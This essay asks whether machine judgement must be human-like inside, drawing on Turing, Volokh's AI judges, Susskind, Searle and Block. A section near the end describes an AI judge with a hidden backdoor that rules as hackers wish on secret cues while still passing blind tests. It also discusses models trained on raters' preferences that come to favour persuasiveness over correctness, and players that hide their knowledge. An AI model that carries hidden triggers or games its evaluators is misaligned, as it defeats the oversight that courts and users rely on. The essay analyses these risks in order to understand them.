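# Does machine judgement need to be human-like inside, or only good enough?

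## What it means to imitate human judgement

AI systems now give advice on health, law and moral questions, often in words that readers cannot tell from an expert's. Good advice on these questions takes judgement, which means weighing the relevant considerations to reach a verdict when no mechanical rule settles the answer. A machine imitates human judgement when it produces what a human expert would produce, whatever process it uses. People disagree about whether imitation is enough, or whether a machine fit to judge must also be human-like inside, meaning that it reasons, understands or feels somewhat as a person does.

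Two patients have each had low back pain for two weeks and want to know whether to have a scan. One asks a doctor and the other asks a machine. Both get the same correct advice, in the same words: keep moving, don't have a scan for now, and go to hospital at once if you develop numbness in the groin or trouble passing urine. What, if anything, does the patient who asked the machine lack?

If a doctor and a machine give two patients the same advice for the same back pain, it is reasonable to say that the machine's judgement lacks nothing, since both backs should heal at the same rate. Someone might object that only the doctor knows what pain is like, or that the doctor would have noticed an odd detail in a patient's story. The second objection is about other patients, whose stories do contain such details, and researchers can test it.

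### Turing's imitation game

The mathematician Alan Turing gave this dispute its best-known form. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a game in which a man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who exchanges typed messages with both and must work out which is the woman. The man tries to cause a mistake and the woman tries to prevent one. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He offered this as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he believed "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

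Turing conceded that a machine might think in a way very unlike a person's and lose the imitation game for that reason. He called this objection very strong, and answered only that it need not trouble us if a machine can play the game well. Losing therefore proves little about whether a machine can think, though success is some evidence that it can. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at UC San Diego have since argued in *Nature* that general intelligence need not follow the human model. According to Erika Johnson's report for the university, they treat Turing-test conversation as only the lowest tier of evidence for general intelligence.

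The objection closest to the patient's case came from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said in 1949 that no machine equals a brain until it can write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it has written it. Turing replied that, if only inner experience counts, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same would then be true of other people, but people instead adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

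Turing added that examiners already use oral examinations to tell understanding from parroting. He imagined one for a machine that writes sonnets. The examiner asks whether "a winter's day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The machine answers that it would scan, but nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison. The machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call the machine "an easy contrivance" if it could keep this up.

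This argument works well against anyone who claims to know that something cannot think just because it is a machine. It does not show that the sonnet-writing machine feels anything, and Turing did not claim that it did. He accepted that consciousness has its mysteries and denied only that we must solve them before deciding whether machines can think. An objector can also say that people follow the polite convention of assuming that others think partly because they have similar bodies and upbringings, which a machine lacks.

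### How a language model learns to answer

Turing thought the practical way to build such a machine was to teach it, and he warned that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside. His warning fits large language models, the kind of AI behind most current advice systems. Lin (2026) describes how they are built in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. Developers first train a network on a vast body of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from what came before. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to improve those predictions. Developers then adjust the same weights by training the network on examples of instructions with good responses, and on human raters' preferences between answers. Finally, a company builds the model into a product with search, software tools and stored records, and feeds their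 results back to the model as it works. Nobody writes the rules by which the model answers a question about back pain. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in 2025 that the strategies its models learn arrive inscrutable to their developers.

The results have improved quickly. In February 2026 the second International AI Safety Report said that leading systems had performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions and could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By the end of that year the best systems often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had solved open problems in mathematics. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that studies often find models diagnose as well as physicians, and sometimes better.

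### The 2025 Turing test result

Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the game with current models in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, work that first appeared in March 2025. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at once, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then had to say which was the person. The players, 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online workers, produced 1,023 usable games.

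OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did best. When it was told to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, interrogators picked it as the human over the actual human in 73% of games. Without that persona, they picked it in 36%. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56% of games when it had the persona. They picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in only 23%, so they were not just guessing.

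An interrogator who knew that the machine was judged human 73% of the time could name whichever player seemed *less* human as the person, and be right nearly three times in four. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) therefore argues that a machine's best possible score should be 50%, and that passing a short, simple version of the test, at which people do badly, shows only that developers can optimise for that version. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that the score is odd, but answer that real people also differ in how human they seem. They conclude that the test measures how well a player fits the interrogator's idea of a person.

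The Turing test is a poor guide to judgement. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. A player's lack of knowledge was among the reasons most often linked to a correct verdict. Hiding what it knows can therefore help a machine win, and Turing expected a good player to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. A patient wants a machine that uses what it knows and doesn't make mistakes on purpose.

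### Indistinguishable to whom, at what, and for how long

A machine is indistinguishable from a person only to a given assessor, on given tasks, in a given time. Turing varied these conditions. In a 1952 BBC discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, he replaced the single interrogator with a jury, whose members would judge many times and should not be experts on machines.

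The choice of assessor can decide the result. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed assessors a short story and two written answers to a question about what a character in it was thinking or doing, one from a person and one from a model. The researchers kept only correct answers, so that assessors could not use errors to tell the two apart. On a scale of sensitivity where zero means guessing, people scored between 1.1 and 1.4 when the model was GPT-4, but only 0.3 to 0.8 when it was the newer GPT-5. GPT-5, as assessor, scored about 2 on the same GPT-5 pairs, and a simple statistical classifier separated the two sources with over 92% accuracy, so the answers did differ in ways that people mostly missed.

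GPT-5 was recognisable largely by its denser punctuation and lack of typing errors, neither of which affects whether an answer is good. An assessor can therefore miss a difference that matters, or correctly identify the machine from an irrelevant one.

The choice of task matters as much. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Turing test held in Finland, where the researchers expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. This did not help the judges much. Their final verdicts were right in 47% of games, wrong in 44%, and undecided in the rest, though these figures are rough because there were only 36 games. In medicine, studies that compare models with physicians often give both a written summary of the case. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* objects that this favours the model, because another clinician has already written the summary.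 A model could match a doctor on a typed account of back pain and still be unable to see how the patient walks.

The effect of time is less clear. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) reports 37 games with no time limit, which lasted about 14 minutes on average. Only one interrogator mistook GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, for the human. In the comparison games, where a man imitated a woman, interrogators were right only 43% of the time. Turing proposed judging the machine against such games, so it clearly failed. But when Jones and Bergen repeated their experiment with games fixed at 15 minutes, GPT-5 with the persona still won 59% of them. The two experiments used different models and very different instructions (Temtsin and colleagues told their model to answer formally, in two sentences at most), so time alone cannot explain the different results. Within the untimed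 games, longer conversations did not make interrogators reliably more accurate.

### Four ways to match an expert

If no assessor can tell the machine's advice from the doctor's, the machine could have matched the doctor's verdicts, the reasons the doctor states, the inner process that led to the verdicts, or the experience of reaching them.

A machine and a doctor can reach the same verdict for entirely different reasons. For example, a doctor may advise against a scan because an early one rarely changes the treatment and often turns up harmless oddities that lead to needless procedures. The machine might only have learned the pattern that patients under fifty do not get scans. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* includes a similar case, in which a model reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning. In *Intelligence without intuition*, a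 small study of low-back pain, expert clinicians gave three reasoning models from 2025 a median rating of "proficient" for their clinical reasoning, but still saw departures from how an expert thinks, above all in intuition.

Even if the machine also gives the doctor's reasons, almost word for word, those reasons may not describe what produced its verdict. The same is true of doctors. An experienced one may recognise ordinary back pain within a minute and work out the textbook justification afterwards, for the notes. Zhao and colleagues tested how well GPT-5's explanations matched its choices by asking it how it had told human answers from machine ones. It named many of the features that predicted its choices, but got the direction of some of them backwards. For instance, it cited greater detail as a sign of machine writing, when it had actually treated detail as a sign of a human. People's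 accounts of their own choices were more accurate, though not perfect.

The machine would match the doctor's inner process if it reached its verdict by the same steps. The match can be partial, and researchers can look for it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computations inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a patient's symptoms, the model identified candidate diagnoses and used them to choose follow-up questions, without writing these steps down. A doctor does something similar, at least in outline.

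Even a machine that took every one of the doctor's steps might feel none of the doctor's unease on hearing about a numb leg. Whether that is possible is itself in dispute, because some philosophers hold that the right process would bring the experience with it. Still, feeling and reasoning can come apart to some extent in the doctor too. At the end of a long shift, the same doctor may go through the same steps and feel nothing in particular for the patient. (That doctor is still having experiences, of course, tiredness among them.)

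### What it is, how anyone could know, and who should care

People arguing about machine judgement tend to mix three questions: what the machine is, how anyone could find out, and whether its users should care. Jefferson made a claim about what a machine is. Turing answered mostly by asking how anyone could know, which is partly why the exchange still feels unfinished. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh addresses the third question when he proposes accepting an AI judge whose opinions persuade as well as a human judge's. The philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", in which someone answers questions in Chinese by following rules without understanding a word, addresses the first. A further question is what people might owe a machine that turned out to be conscious.

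Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Most people in Zhao and colleagues' experiment had trouble telling GPT-5's answers from human ones, even though the answers differed. Proof that a machine feels nothing would not by itself give the patient a reason to refuse its advice. The patient might mind the lack of feeling itself, as someone might mind learning that a condolence letter came from a machine. Or the patient might care what happens inside the machine because it helps predict what the machine will do next. If the machine correctly advised against a scan only because patients under fifty do not usually get one, it may give the same advice to a forty-year-old whose groin has gone numb.

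## The view that only the results matter

According to the outcome view, whether a system is fit to judge depends only on its results. Someone who holds this view would test the machine on patients who need to go to hospital immediately, such as a forty-year-old whose groin has gone numb, and count how often it sends them there. If it did so as reliably as doctors do, they would see no reason to reject it because of what goes on inside it.

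This view is fairly easy to accept for advice about back pain, because time usually shows whether the advice was right, but it is harder to accept for a court, where the losing side may always believe that the judge got it wrong. In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019), then a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, applies the view to courts. He asks readers to suppose that a program can pass a Turing test, then that it can argue like a lawyer, and then that it can write like a judge. He presents this as a thought experiment and allows that such a program might never exist. Programs have since passed the Turing test, at least in games of five to fifteen minutes.

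### Output and method

The first of Volokh's four principles is "Consider the Output, Not the Method". He argues that if a program diagnoses illness reliably enough, it is intelligent enough to be a diagnostician, and people should use it whether or not they call it intelligent. He would rather drop the word and ask whether the program is effective.

A judge's output, for Volokh, includes a written opinion as well as a ruling. He expects AI judges to write more opinions than human judges, who often decide a motion in one line. People accept those one-line rulings partly because they trust the judge's character or oath, and a program has only its written justification to offer. The opinion has to support the decision, but it need not describe how the program reached it. (Volokh thinks human judges often can't give a true account of that either.)

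### The Modified John Henry Test

The second principle is "Compare the Results to Results Reached by Humans". Volokh names his test after John Henry, an American folk hero who hammered holes in rock for railway explosives and raced the steam drill that threatened to replace him. John Henry won the race but died of the effort. Volokh thinks the victory was irrelevant, because the railway could never have hired a whole team of John Henrys and only needed a drill that beat the workers it could get.

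In the test, a program competes against, say, ten average performers in its field, and everyone does the same ten tasks. Where nobody can measure the results objectively, a panel of perhaps ten experts assesses them without knowing which contestant is the program. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human contestant. Volokh calls this the "Ordinary Schlub Criterion", though the schlubs vary with the job. A program that wants a seat on the Supreme Court must match experienced appellate judges, who are the usual candidates, and not the average applicant for a local trial court. (Whether the human average is the right bar at all is a separate question.)

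To illustrate the test, suppose ten judges and a program write opinions in the same ten cases, and ten retired judges say whether each opinion persuades them, so the highest possible score is 100. The human judges score 81, 70, 66, 62, 60, 58, 55, 52, 50 and 46, an average of 60. The program scores 64 and passes, even though three of the ten judges score higher, the best by 17 points.

A court that gave all its cases to this program would gain four points on average, but a litigant who would otherwise have drawn the best judge would be worse off. The total also doesn't show where the program goes wrong, since it could score 64 by persuading all ten assessors in six cases, four of them in a seventh, and nobody in the other three. Volokh similarly says that examiners of courtroom interpreters should weigh mistakes by how serious they are, because translating "I didn't do it" as "I did it" is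 much worse than phrasing something clumsily.

### Persuasion as the measure

Under Volokh's third principle, "Use Persuasion as the Criterion for Comparison", the assessors should look for persuasiveness. This is a natural criterion for lawyers' briefs, since clients pay lawyers to persuade. Volokh applies it to judges too, because they also write to persuade the parties to accept the ruling, their colleagues to join it and higher courts to uphold it.

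On this view, a program that writes winning briefs needs only one more part to become a judge, which Volokh calls a "likely persuasion meter". The program writes the most persuasive opinion it can for each possible result, the meter estimates how persuasive each opinion would be to a chosen group of assessors, and the program picks the result with the highest-scoring opinion. Say a landlord wants to evict a tenant. If the best opinion for the tenant would persuade 70% of assessors and the best one for the landlord would persuade 55%, the program rules for the tenant.

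Volokh would judge a program's fact-finding by its accuracy rather than its persuasiveness. He would give the contestants recorded testimony from cases where the examiners already know who is lying, perhaps because conclusive evidence turned up later, and count how often each contestant finds the truth.

### Promotion from drafting to deciding

The fourth principle is "Promote AIs from First-Draft-Writers to Decisionmakers". Volokh starts with jobs that he expects few people to object to a program doing, such as interpreting for witnesses and writing briefs. The program would next draft opinions to a judge's instructions, and then recommend results. If judges almost never needed to change its drafts, and the program also passed the blind test, Volokh would let it decide. He compares this to a law firm making an associate a partner, after which the firm stops checking each piece of work and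 relies on one overall assessment of the person.

Volokh objects that keeping a human judge to sign the drafts would bring back human prejudices, such as a liking for charismatic lawyers or for donors to the judge's election campaign. He would try the system first in private arbitration, where the parties can consent to it. A consumer group and a business group could agree in advance on test cases and acceptable results. He accepts that AI judges would generally require constitutional changes in the United States, and that the public might want to reserve the most divisive questions for a human council.

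However, a low rate of corrections is weaker evidence than it looks. Judges may leave drafts alone because the drafts are good, or because the judges have stopped reading them closely. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics programme at the University of Texas, calls the tendency to rely too much on automated systems "automation bias", and cites pilots who followed bad advice from a failure detector. The blind test avoids this problem because its assessors don't know which opinions come from the program, so the argument depends mostly on that test.

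### Judge Hal and Judge Robby

The legal scholars Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen had objected that judging means following rules, which requires a social upbringing and a commitment to the rules, and that a machine has neither. Volokh replies by imagining two AI judges. Judge Hal's programmers have given it the rules of law, with instructions for applying them and resolving conflicts between them. Judge Robby does something that hardly resembles following rules. It might generate millions of possible opinions and screen them with an algorithm that compares each one to the binding precedents.

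If the assessors in the blind test find Robby's opinions more consistent with the law than Hal's, Volokh sees no reason to prefer Hal just because Hal "really" follows rules. Hal deserves the job if it wins, but only because its opinions were better. Volokh likewise values a human judge's oath and sense of responsibility as means to good decisions.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants a rule-follower for the sake of decisions that fit the rules. It is less satisfying when the two judges tie. A court choosing between them could reasonably ask which would cope better with a kind of case that the test left out, and knowing that Hal applies stated rules while Robby matches opinions to old ones would help it answer. Volokh could accept this, because the court would still care about the method only as a way to predict results.

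### Wise judgments and wise judges

People also want judges to be wise, compassionate and merciful. Volokh quotes a 1968 song by the Russian songwriter Yuliy Kim, written in honour of two lawyers who defended Soviet dissidents. The lawyer in the song looks at the grey-haired judges, sees people with families much like anyone else's, and thinks they should be ashamed not to understand other people, a reproach nobody could make to a program.

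Volokh answers that the assessors can judge opinions by whatever they value, including wisdom and compassion in their own sense of those words, and the program may win on that measure too. It would then produce wise judgments without being a wise judge, and Volokh thinks the judgments are what people should look for. For example, he argues that if readers reliably find a program's translations of poetry moving, it should not matter to them that the program feels nothing.

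The distinction is most convincing when a person cares only about what is decided. A prisoner who gets two years instead of five gets out three years earlier, whoever or whatever passed the sentence. The distinction is less convincing for a victim who wants another person to acknowledge what happened. A panel can't judge whether an opinion provides that acknowledgement without knowing whether a person wrote it, and Volokh's test depends on the panel not knowing.

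### Susskind on process and outcome

Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology, makes a similar argument about all the professions. In *AI, work and ‘outcome-thinking’* (2018), he recalls telling two thousand neurosurgeons that patients want health rather than neurosurgeons, and that in fifty years they may get it without anyone cutting into their heads. In his view, someone who insists that clients will always need a trusted human adviser has confused the means with the end.

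In his 2025 book *How to Think About AI*, Susskind explains why clever people disagree so sharply about the technology by distinguishing process-thinkers, who want to know how a system works, from outcome-thinkers, who want to know what it achieves. According to LLRX's *Richard Susskind on AI for Lawyers*, his examples are the linguist Noam Chomsky, a process-thinker who thinks AI is nearly worthless, and the statesman Henry Kissinger, an outcome-thinker who had the highest praise for it.

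Susskind thinks the main thing process-thinkers miss is that a machine can deliver what people want without working as people do. In his 2018 essay, he gives the example of barristers, who take comfort that no robot can make a closing speech in court. That doesn't matter if the court takes its evidence and arguments in writing, online, because then there are no closing speeches.

Susskind also thinks that focusing on process keeps people fixed on the present. Michael Cross, reviewing *How to Think About AI* for the *Law Gazette*, reports the worry that process-thinkers will regulate today's technology and neglect what comes next. Professionals also focus on process because they have spent years mastering it. Botsford, in *Book review*, quotes Susskind's remark that their status and often their wealth are "inextricably linked to their craft". Susskind finds that doctors readily see a future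 for AI in law, and lawyers in auditing, but that each group makes an exception for itself, which he calls "not-us thinking".

This may well be true of many lawyers and doctors, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. A surgeon whose career is at stake can still be right that a machine is unsafe, just as the company selling it can be right that it works. A process-thinker who looks inside a machine to predict its results is not confusing means with ends.

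Volokh keeps the judicial opinion and changes who writes it, so he can compare the program's work with a human judge's. Susskind goes further by expecting many such products to disappear, along with some of the problems that created the need for them. It would be hard to run a blind test between a judge's opinion and a system that prevented the dispute, so anyone who agrees with Susskind needs another way to tell a good outcome from a bad one.

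In the 2018 essay Susskind accepted three limits on outcome-thinking. First, some ways of working might be valuable in themselves, though he struggled to think of any. Second, a new system might depend on the people it replaces and deteriorate once they are gone. Volokh sees a version of this problem in his own scheme, because a world of AI judges would eventually run out of retired human judges to assess them. He hopes that scholars and activists would still know enough law to do it. Third, clients may not know what is good for them, so what they want may not be what they need. This third limit is the most awkward for Volokh, because his test relies on a panel recognising a good opinion.

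### Does persuading experts show that an opinion is correct?

Volokh prefers persuasion to correctness as a test because people disagree about what is correct, and one reader may find several answers to the same legal question defensible. But every reader of an opinion can say whether it persuaded them. In ordinary litigation, too, the side that persuades the judge wins, even if nobody can prove that it deserved to.

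In *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, Hasday (2025) considers how one could show that a machine judges more accurately than people, starting with baseball. Human umpires miscall about 8% of balls and strikes, and even opponents of the radar-based "robot umpire" concede that it is more accurate. But people still disagree about what counts as a correct call. A pitch that only clips the edge of the three-dimensional strike zone is arguably a strike under the written rule, but human umpires usually call it a ball, and players and fans expect them to. Courts have similar disputes about what the rules require, and they have no instrument comparable to radar.

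Volokh's stronger argument is that the assessors can hardly call a program bad at judging if it keeps convincing them that its decisions are right. By "persuaded" he means that they come to agree with the result, not that they admire the opinion's legal craft. He doesn't think they would be easy to fool, because they would be retired judges with decades of practice at resisting clever advocates.

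People can recognise beforehand that a sufficiently good writer might convince them of something wrong, even though nobody can sensibly say "I am convinced by this opinion, and it is wrong". Someone who has watched a champion debater win from both sides of the same motion has reason to discount the debater's next victory, however convincing it feels at the time.

This could affect the test, as another example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that each case has one right result, and that a judge's opinion is equally likely to defend the right result or the wrong one. An ordinary judge's opinion persuades the panel 80% of the time when it defends the right result and 40% of the time when it defends the wrong one, so a persuaded panel is right two times out of three. A much better writer persuades the panel 95% of the time when right and 90% when wrong. This writer's average score is far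 higher, 92.5% against 60%, but a persuaded panel is now right only about 51% of the time, barely better than chance.

Volokh's design partly addresses this. His program writes the best opinion it can for each result, so both sides get an equally skilled writer. If the law favours the tenant, the tenant's opinion ought to come out ahead when the two are compared. In his first sketch, a human judge reads all the opinions and adopts the most persuasive, which seems a sensible safeguard. In his second, the program compares them and the judge sees only the winner. The blind test doesn't ensure equal skill, because the program competes with human judges, who may write less well.

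The problem would probably get worse if developers trained a program to pass. They already adjust language models to suit human raters' preferences, and they could do the same with the preferences of retired judges. This training reinforces whatever earns good ratings, which would include careful use of precedent but might also include a confident tone, or leaving out an awkward case that the assessors were unlikely to remember. Judge Robby, which searches through millions of opinions, has a similar weakness. If its screening algorithm overrates even a few bad opinions, a search that large is likely to find them. All of this could happen without anyone intending to deceive. The retired judges' experience may not help much, because it comes from hearing human advocates, who cannot try a million versions of an argument and who usually face an opponent eager to point out what they left out.

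A bigger panel would help only if its members made different mistakes. Hasday discusses the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If each member is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of eleven about 75%. A program trained on what persuades judges in general would tend to find the mistakes that judges share, so all eleven could be wrong together.

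Volokh concedes part of this when he discusses judges who develop the law, since they must often predict what a new rule will do. He says a program might pass the test because its assessors make the same errors in prediction as it does. He still thinks the test is the best measure available, since people choose human judges by equally fallible means. That is a fair defence against anyone who wants a perfect test, but a program may have been trained over millions of attempts to produce what its assessors like to read, and human candidates usually have not.

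One of Hasday's proposals avoids some of the difficulty. A program could show that it is more accurate than trial judges by agreeing more often than they do with the human appeal judges who review their rulings. The appeal judges would not have read the program's opinion, so its prose could not have swayed them. But the program would repeat their errors, and matching them is a poor standard for anyone who thinks the appeal courts are wrong.

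If an opinion persuades experts, that is some evidence that it is correct, but how strong the evidence is depends on how the program learned to persuade. A program that learned to find the best reading of the law and a program that learned what retired judges enjoy could get the same marks. To tell them apart, an examiner would need either a harder test or some knowledge of their methods, which Volokh's first principle sets aside.

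### Hacking and glitches

Volokh takes the practical dangers more seriously than the philosophical ones. A hacker might alter an AI judge's code, or one of its designers might add a hidden way to control it and sell access. He imagines a Supreme Court of programs that vote as the hackers wish, but only when a case contains certain cues. The program might also have an unintended glitch. For example, it could have learned that certain words in a brief tend to go with winning, and litigants who found this out would start to use them.

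Human judges have equivalents of both problems. Criminals bribe or threaten them, and litigants hire lawyers whom the judge is known to like. Volokh still thinks the danger may be greater with AI judges. A single program might decide most of the cases in a jurisdiction, so someone who corrupted it would gain far more than by corrupting one human judge. People also have some idea of the mistakes that human judges make, and they don't expect a set of magic words to win a case outright, which is at least conceivable with a program.

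Volokh's remedies for one danger can make another worse. If the government publishes the program, an advocacy group can check it for bias by rerunning a case with only the defendant's race changed, which nobody can reliably do with a human judge. But a rich litigant can then run thousands of versions of an argument and submit the one that works. Volokh also suggests having several separately designed programs vote on factual questions, so that one faulty design would not decide a case alone. He tentatively concludes that these dangers are major but should not rule out AI judges.

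The blind test offers little protection against a program that misbehaves only when it meets a rare cue, because such a program would write excellent opinions in all ten test cases and pass. This is presumably why Volokh wants experts to audit the code for hidden controls and glitches, although he expects that much of what a successful program has learned will be hard for people to read. Such an audit is consistent with the outcome view, because the auditors are looking for bad results that have not happened yet, but it means that even someone who cares only about results may have to inspect the machine's method.

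## The view that judgement requires understanding

Someone can accept everything Volokh says about blind tests and still deny that the winning program judged anything. When a thermometer shows 39 degrees, a nurse judges that the patient has a fever. The thermometer is more accurate than the nurse's hand, but nobody thinks it judges, because it doesn't understand what a fever is. Judging means weighing considerations, and on this view that requires understanding them. A program without understanding would give verdicts only in the sense that a thermometer gives temperatures, however good the verdicts were.

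Understanding differs from consciousness. A patient who understands the advice about back pain knows, roughly, what "numbness" and "hospital" mean and what to do if the groin goes numb. Consciousness is having experiences, such as the pain itself. A dog with a bad back feels pain but doesn't understand the advice, and a doctor understands the word "numbness" even while thinking about something else. Philosophers disagree about whether something that was never conscious could understand language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, people who think it could may hold that a program understands without holding that it feels anything.

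### Searle's Chinese room

*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) gives the best-known argument that running a program is not enough for understanding. Searle's example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. People who hear this infer, without being told, that he didn't eat the hamburger. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained a description of what normally happens in restaurants. Searle argued against "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands such stories. He did not object to using computers as tools for studying the mind.

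Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to which others, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside are sending in stories and questions, and he is handing back answers. He becomes so good at this that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's. The people outside also send him stories and questions in English, which he answers equally well. He understands the English stories, but he has no idea what the Chinese ones are about.

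Searle later set the argument out in steps. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* gives his 1990 version, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Programs are formal. They operate on symbols by their shape (syntax).
2. Minds have contents. Thoughts are about things, such as hamburgers (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself does not amount to semantics and is not enough to produce it.
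4. So programs by themselves do not amount to minds and are not enough to produce them.

Some critics attack the first premise. They say a program on a shelf is only a set of symbols, but a running computer is a physical machine with causes and effects. The philosopher David Chalmers parodied Searle by arguing that recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't enough for crumbliness, and therefore nobody can make a crumbly cake by following a recipe. This may miss Searle's point, because in his thought experiment he is running the program and still doesn't understand Chinese.

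Few people dispute the second premise, so most of the argument depends on the third, which the Chinese room is meant to support. Inside the room, Searle has all the syntax but, it seems, no semantics.

Searle denied only that the right program would be enough to make a machine think, which is a narrower conclusion than people often suppose. He thought that machines could think, because brains are machines, and he allowed that people might build a thinking machine out of different materials if it had the same causal powers as a brain. A computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, he observed, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

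That comparison does not settle the question, because a simulated storm produces no rain, but a simulated calculation produces a real answer, and a simulated doctor might produce real advice. Searle replied that a computer that prints "4" does not know that it means four. This is plausible for an adding machine, but it restates the claim about understanding without supporting it.

The argument still applies to language models, even though nobody wrote the rules they follow. In principle, someone with a pencil and an enormous amount of time could do all of a model's arithmetic by hand and produce a perfect answer in Chinese without learning any Chinese.

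### The systems, robot and other-minds replies

The most common reply to Searle is that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the notes, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

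This answer assumes that any understanding in Searle's head would have to be his own. The philosopher David Cole suggests asking the room, in Chinese, how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The answers won't be about Searle's height or breakfast. So if anyone understands the Chinese, it is someone other than Searle, and his ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that there is no such person. Searle thought it absurd to suppose that there was one. The only reason to suppose so is that the answers are good, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough. Both points seem partly right, which leaves open whether anything in the room understands Chinese.

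Another reply puts the computer inside a robot with cameras and arms, so that it can connect the Chinese word for hamburger with hamburgers. Searle noted that people who give this reply already concede that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the cameras, and some that he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and learns nothing about hamburgers. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this shows only that a man in the robot's head is the wrong sort of connection to the world, and that some other connection might work.

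According to the other-minds reply, which is close to Turing's answer to Jefferson, people credit each other with understanding because of how they behave, and should do the same for computers. Searle answered that he was asking what people have when they understand, not how anyone knows that they do. He argued that understanding can't be just a program and its output, because the Chinese room has both without understanding.

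This answer leaves nobody able to tell who understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that natural selection could not have favoured understanding if it made no difference to behaviour. This objection is strong if understanding means a conscious experience of grasping the meaning, which is what *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* (Loginov, Vasilyev and colleagues, 2026) says Searle meant. It is much weaker if understanding is an ability, such as the ability to apply a word's meaning in a new situation, because an ability does affect behaviour.

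Loginov and colleagues also doubt that the room could pass an unrestricted Turing test, because ordinary conversation depends on time, context and things that speakers point to. Someone might ask, for example, how long the room took over its last answer. Either the questioner has to avoid such remarks, which makes the test easier, or Searle needs some access to events outside, which may let him begin to work out what some of the symbols mean.

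### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold any conversation of a fixed length but that, he thought, obviously had no intelligence. He did not argue that no program could be intelligent. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason, which is closer to understanding than to consciousness.

Suppose the conversation lasts an hour. People can type only so many sentences in that time, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. A large team of programmers lists every conversation in which the machine's side would be sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After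 the interrogator replies, the machine picks a conversation that begins with those three sentences and prints the fourth, and so on for the whole hour.

The list grows quickly even in a miniature version. If the interrogator can choose from only 1,000 sentences each turn, and the programmers write one reply for each possible sequence of sentences, they need 1,000 replies for the first turn, a million for the second and a billion for the third. The programmers write all of these before the conversation starts, so the machine only has to look them up.

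Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". It can make a clever pun only if a programmer thought of that pun for exactly that conversation. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant moves all come from the grandmasters.

If Block is right, no behavioural test of fixed length can define intelligence, however expert the examiners, because his machine would pass it. Whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. But this doesn't mean the inside has to be human-like. Block imagines Martians who trade with people and write for their journals, and whose minds turn out to work quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument rules out only one very simple way of producing answers.

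The patient with back pain could use a machine of this kind, for which doctors have written a reply in advance to everything a patient could type. The forty-year-old whose groin has gone numb is sent to hospital because a doctor foresaw that exact message. The machine has judged nothing, but the patient has received a judgement that a doctor made in advance, and has no reason to complain. The machine's lack of understanding never harms anyone because, by stipulation, it covers every case, which no developer can promise of a real system.

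### A table too large to exist

The obvious objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. Block himself calculates how many conversations are possible. There are about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and he supposes that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, there are (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>1500</sup>, possible conversations. The observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. If the machine stored a single reply to each remark, only the interrogator's 50 sentences could vary, but that would still leave 10<sup>750</sup> branches.

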